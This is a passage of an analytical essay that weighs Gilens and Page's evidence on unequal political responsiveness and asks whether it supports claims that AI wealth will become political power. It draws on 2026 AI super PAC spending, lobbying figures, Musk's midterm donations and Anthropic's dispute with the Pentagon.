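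On Gelman's blog, Enns called this strong evidence that policy responds to the general public, and argued that more political engagement could have an even greater effect. The model makes it unlikely that the link between opinion and policy is only a by-product of lobbying, but it can't show whose views officials respond to. The public's support for a policy correlates at 0.99 with support at the 50th income percentile, but also at 0.95 with support at both the 10th and 90th percentiles, so public support would have a large coefficient even if officials listened only to the affluent. The model's estimates are therefore consistent with Gilens and Page's conclusion.

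### Evidence from other data

Researchers have looked for the same pattern elsewhere, with mixed results. In *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (2021), Elkjær and Klitgaard reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies and found that, overall, policy reflects the preferences of the rich better than those of others, though results vary considerably between studies and models. According to *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?*, a summary by the Oxford research project WEALTHPOL, the strongest predictor of an extreme result in their review was the type of model. Most findings that the rich completely dominate come from regressions that include several income groups at once, as the 2014 model does.

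The review also found that responsiveness is about as unequal in Europe as in the United States. Private money plays a smaller part in most European election campaigns, so if the European results are sound, donations can't fully explain the inequality. Elkjær and the political scientist Torben Iversen suggest that people with higher incomes follow the economy more closely and adjust their views to it, so a government reacting to the same conditions appears to be following their views. They found that changes in redistributive policy match the preferences of the affluent, while the long-run level of redistribution matches those of the middle class.

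Several of the European studies use methods that Enns disputes. He lists Wouter Schakel's 2021 study of the Netherlands among those that analyse only policies with a preference gap. Noam Lupu and Alejandro Tirado Castro's 2023 study of Spain is among those that use the gap as a predictor. When the gap is the only predictor, the two groups' coefficients must be equal and opposite, because b × (affluent − poor) equals b × affluent − b × poor. When Enns simulated a government equally responsive to both groups, this method gave a statistically significant difference 31% of the time.

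Evidence that doesn't rely on surveys is scarcer. Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how the state's poorest and richest neighbourhoods voted on the same proposals. They did not find that people with lower incomes were less well represented.

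## From affluent households to AI fortunes

Worries about AI fortunes concern people much richer than the households on $146,000 a year that Gilens and Page used as a stand-in for the wealthy. Gilens and Page conceded that such households are neither very rich nor very elite, but reasoned that where the affluent disagree with average citizens, truly wealthy people probably disagree in the same direction and by more.

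Their evidence was 13 policy questions from a 2011 national survey. Across those questions, the preferences of the top 2% of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10%, but at only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. This is encouraging, but 13 questions is very few. If they were a random sample of policy issues, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.72 to 0.97 in the first case and from 0.22 to 0.90 in the second. The top 2% also contains more than two million households, and hardly any of them are billionaires.

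Gilens and Page also argued that the 2014 coefficient for the affluent probably understates the influence of the superrich, because a poor measure of what elites want should weaken the measured link between their wishes and policy. Enns replies that the affluent are more like a household of two teachers than a billionaire. Two salaries of $73,000 are enough to put a household in the affluent group, which supports his comparison.

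Whether the superrich have still more influence depends on why policy follows the affluent, if it does. If officials listen to the superrich, and the affluent merely share many of their views, then the affluent are an imperfect proxy for the superrich, and Gilens and Page are right that the superrich have more influence than the estimate shows. But if officials listen to upper-middle-class people, whom they resemble and often meet, then the coefficient measures upper-middle-class influence and is not evidence about billionaires. The regression results would look the same in both cases.

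The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Affluent Authoritarianism* makes a harsher complaint, that researchers are so fixated on opinion that, after finding average voters unimportant, they look for another group whose opinions count. A billionaire who funds campaigns may get results that have little to do with how other rich people answer surveys.

### What wealthy Americans want

*Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (2013), by Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright, surveyed richer people. Its 83 respondents, all from the Chicago area, were roughly in the top 1% by wealth and had a median wealth of $7.5 million.

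| The government should… | Wealthy respondents | General public |
|---|---|---|
| spend whatever is necessary on good public schools for all children | 35% | 87% |
| set a minimum wage that keeps full-time workers' families out of poverty | 40% | 78% |
| provide jobs for people who can't find private employment | 8% | 53% |

With 83 respondents, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, much smaller than these gaps. But the public's answers come from other surveys, and wealthy Chicagoans may not be typical of wealthy Americans. About two-thirds of the respondents had given money to political causes in the previous year, and about half had recently contacted a congressional office.

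The results fit Gilens and Page's expectation that the wealthy differ from the public in the same direction as the affluent, but by more. They also show where the affluent could be a poor stand-in for the wealthy. Gilens's affluent, for example, mostly wanted government help for students who couldn't afford college, though the comparison is loose because the wealthy Chicagoans answered a different question about schools. On some issues the affluent may side with the public against the wealthy, and their preferences would then be a misleading guide to whether the wealthy got their way. The Chicago survey can't show whether the wealthy got their way either, because it recorded what they wanted and did, not whether policy followed.

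### The AI argument in four steps

The argument that AI fortunes will turn into political power combines four claims:

1. AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital.
2. A small number of people own most of that capital.
3. Those people turn their wealth into influence over policy.
4. The resulting policies protect their wealth or add to it.

Several writers make some or all of these claims. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours says in its guide *Extreme power concentration* that automation by default sends less money to workers and more to owners, and that concentrated wealth makes it easier for the richest to gain political influence. Bell and Korinek (2024) describe a feedback loop in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, in which inequality gives elites more influence and the weakened democracy then loses its power to reduce inequality. The economist Paul Krugman (2026)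 thinks that loop was running before AI arrived. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, he calls the concentration of American wealth both a cause and an effect of policies such as low taxes on capital and weak antitrust enforcement.

The claims about income and ownership are economic forecasts that could turn out wrong, and Gilens's surveys provide no evidence for or against them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers a world in which advanced AI is cheap to develop and run. In that world, the leading AI companies would lose much of their market power, although a few companies selling AI applications might still grow very large.

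Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, is also one of the few writers on this subject who demonstrably rely on Gilens. A footnote cites the 2012 book and two other works as evidence that wealthy Americans already have far more influence over policy than the middle class or the poor. It supports a passage about AI companies spending their new capital on lobbying, political patronage and persuasion. The footnote doesn't mention any criticism of the finding, though Bashir, Enns, and Branham and colleagues had all published theirs by then. Carvalho also writes "wealthy", although Gilens measured households at the 90th percentile.

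Others make the argument without citing Gilens and Page. Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, writes that capitalists outbid ordinary people for influence over politicians and the media, and mentions neither Gilens nor Page. Bell and Korinek's summary of their article, published by the Brookings Institution, doesn't name them either. Rejecting the finding is therefore not enough to refute the AI argument, which can be made without it.

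### How much weight the finding can bear

The finding bears on only one of the four claims, that wealth buys influence, and only loosely. Gilens compared people at different income ranks, but didn't measure what happens when the people at the top become richer. If AI multiplied every billionaire's fortune by ten, the 90th percentile of income might hardly change, and the data wouldn't show how much extra influence the new money had bought. The steep rise in his slopes between the 70th and 90th percentiles is a poor basis for extrapolating to higher incomes, because those slopes come from the gap method that Enns showed to be unreliable.

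The affluent, meaning households at the 90th percentile, live mostly on salaries. If AI moves income from workers to owners, many of these households will lose income. A government that really followed their preferences might then protect accountants, lawyers and programmers from AI, at the owners' expense.

The 2014 result for interest groups is a better match for AI companies, and it has held up best under criticism. It supports the claim that organised business affects policy. But Gilens and Page's index doesn't account for how much each group spends, so the result can't show that a richer AI industry would affect policy more than a poorer one.

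Because the data are old, there is reason to suspect that the superrich have more influence now. The last outcomes in the main file are from 2006, four years before the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United v. FEC*. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), corporations and extremely wealthy individuals have been a major and growing source of election spending since that ruling. They usually spend through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, or through "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. Gilens's data end too early to measure the effect of these channels.

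### Power without donors

Another argument about AI and democracy concerns how much owners and governments need workers, and it doesn't depend on any claim about money in politics. Carvalho notes that European elites in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power partly because they feared unrest, and that factory owners needed educated, healthy and cooperative workers. If AI and robots can do the work, owners no longer need the workers and lose nothing if they strike. 80,000 Hours adds that governments now have a selfish reason to look after citizens, because citizens pay taxes and do productive work. A government that drew nearly all its revenue from AI companies would lose that reason.

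All of this could happen in a country that had banned political donations. Whether few or many people owned the AI companies also wouldn't matter much, since Carvalho treats the loss of bargaining power as independent of how concentrated the industry becomes. The argument therefore doesn't depend on whether Gilens and Page's finding is correct.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) lists lobbying and donations among the ways economic power affects states. It adds that politicians may favour an industry without being pressured, because their constituents' prosperity depends on it. A regression on donors or lobbying positions would largely miss this effect.

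AI could also change what the public wants. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to shift opinion, with costs rising disproportionately for larger shifts. Because the elite doesn't know which policy it will want next, it does best either to leave opinion alone or to move it towards an even split, where a small shift can change the majority. Cheaper persuasion through AI speeds up the move towards an even split. If two opposed elites take turns in power, each also has a reason to move opinion to where the other can't easily shift it back, so the public may end up less divided. The paper is theoretical and has no data on real elites, but it describes a kind of power that Gilens can't detect with his data, because he takes public opinion as given.

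### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterm elections were something of a public test of the claim that wealth buys influence. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and dark-money groups before the vote, according to the Campaign Legal Center.

AI super PACs disagree about how to regulate AI. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

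In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from federal filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on AI. Stan's figures for the race are slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First in support. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future spent much less than its rival and its target still lost, but it didn't get a nominee who opposed AI safety measures.

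After that, the industry mostly avoided close contests. Shortly before the November vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the networks' own advertisements had largely avoided mentioning AI.

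Elon Musk spent far more than either network. He founded the AI company xAI but made most of his fortune with Tesla and SpaceX, so he is only partly an example of AI wealth. Mesa (2026), in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*, puts his donations to Republican causes at $445.6 million through 14 October. More than $200 million went into the Texas Senate race, which the Democrat James Talarico won. Democrats took both chambers of Congress and are preparing to examine Musk's companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's $445 million political gamble backfires as Democrats win big* (2026). Those companies do billions of dollars of business with the federal government, so the donations may have left him worse off.

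### Lobbying, and a defeat in court

The companies spend less on lobbying than their backers spend on elections, but their lobbying spending is rising. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its to $3.53 million, according to *Financial Times* figures reported in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google, at about $6.5 million, and Microsoft, at about $5 million, spent about as much as in earlier years. The companies are trying to limit regulation and to shape the rules on data centres and advanced models. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company.

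Anthropic's lobbying didn't prevent its most serious conflict with the government. The company had sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), notes that a federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

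Judges aren't supposed to respond to lobbying, so the Pentagon's decision is a better test of political influence than the ruling. Anthropic, a rich and fast-growing AI company, wanted limits on how the government used its product, and the government punished it for asking. This is a single case, and Anthropic's rivals may have done better. But it counts against the idea that AI wealth reliably leads to favourable policy, particularly where officials can appeal to national security.

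### Why spending isn't influence

Election results are poor evidence that AI money doesn't work, and they would have been equally poor evidence that it does if the industry's candidates had won. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which the AI super PACs modelled themselves, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Gilens's hypothetical group B has the same kind of success rate, because it opposes policies that would fail anyway.

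Companies also spend more when they are in trouble. The rise in AI lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 came as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of tighter regulation, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Heavy lobbying might therefore correlate with more regulation, even if the lobbying had softened every rule. When two networks with opposite aims spend on the same race, as they did over Bores, some of their spending may also cancel out.

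Political spending can influence lawmakers even when it fails to win elections, because the threat of it can be enough. White argues that much of the crypto network's leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of it, and thinks that its losses have weakened that leverage. Stan (2026) says in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the super PACs backed by OpenAI's leaders and by Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm aim to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent on attacks against Bores might quietly drop a bill, which election results would not show.

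Congress would provide better evidence. Researchers could check whether lawmakers whom the networks have supported or attacked then vote differently on AI from similar lawmakers whom the networks left alone. They could also see whether Congress passes the national law that Leading the Future wants. On Gilens and Page's figures, it would have only about a 50% chance of passing with strong support from both the affluent and organised interests, and the industry is split over it. Stopping new federal rules is easier because most proposals fail anyway, but for the same reason a failed bill would prove little about the industry's power. Under Gilens's four-year rule, a researcher who asked the public about these proposals in late 2026 would have to wait until late 2030 to record the outcome.
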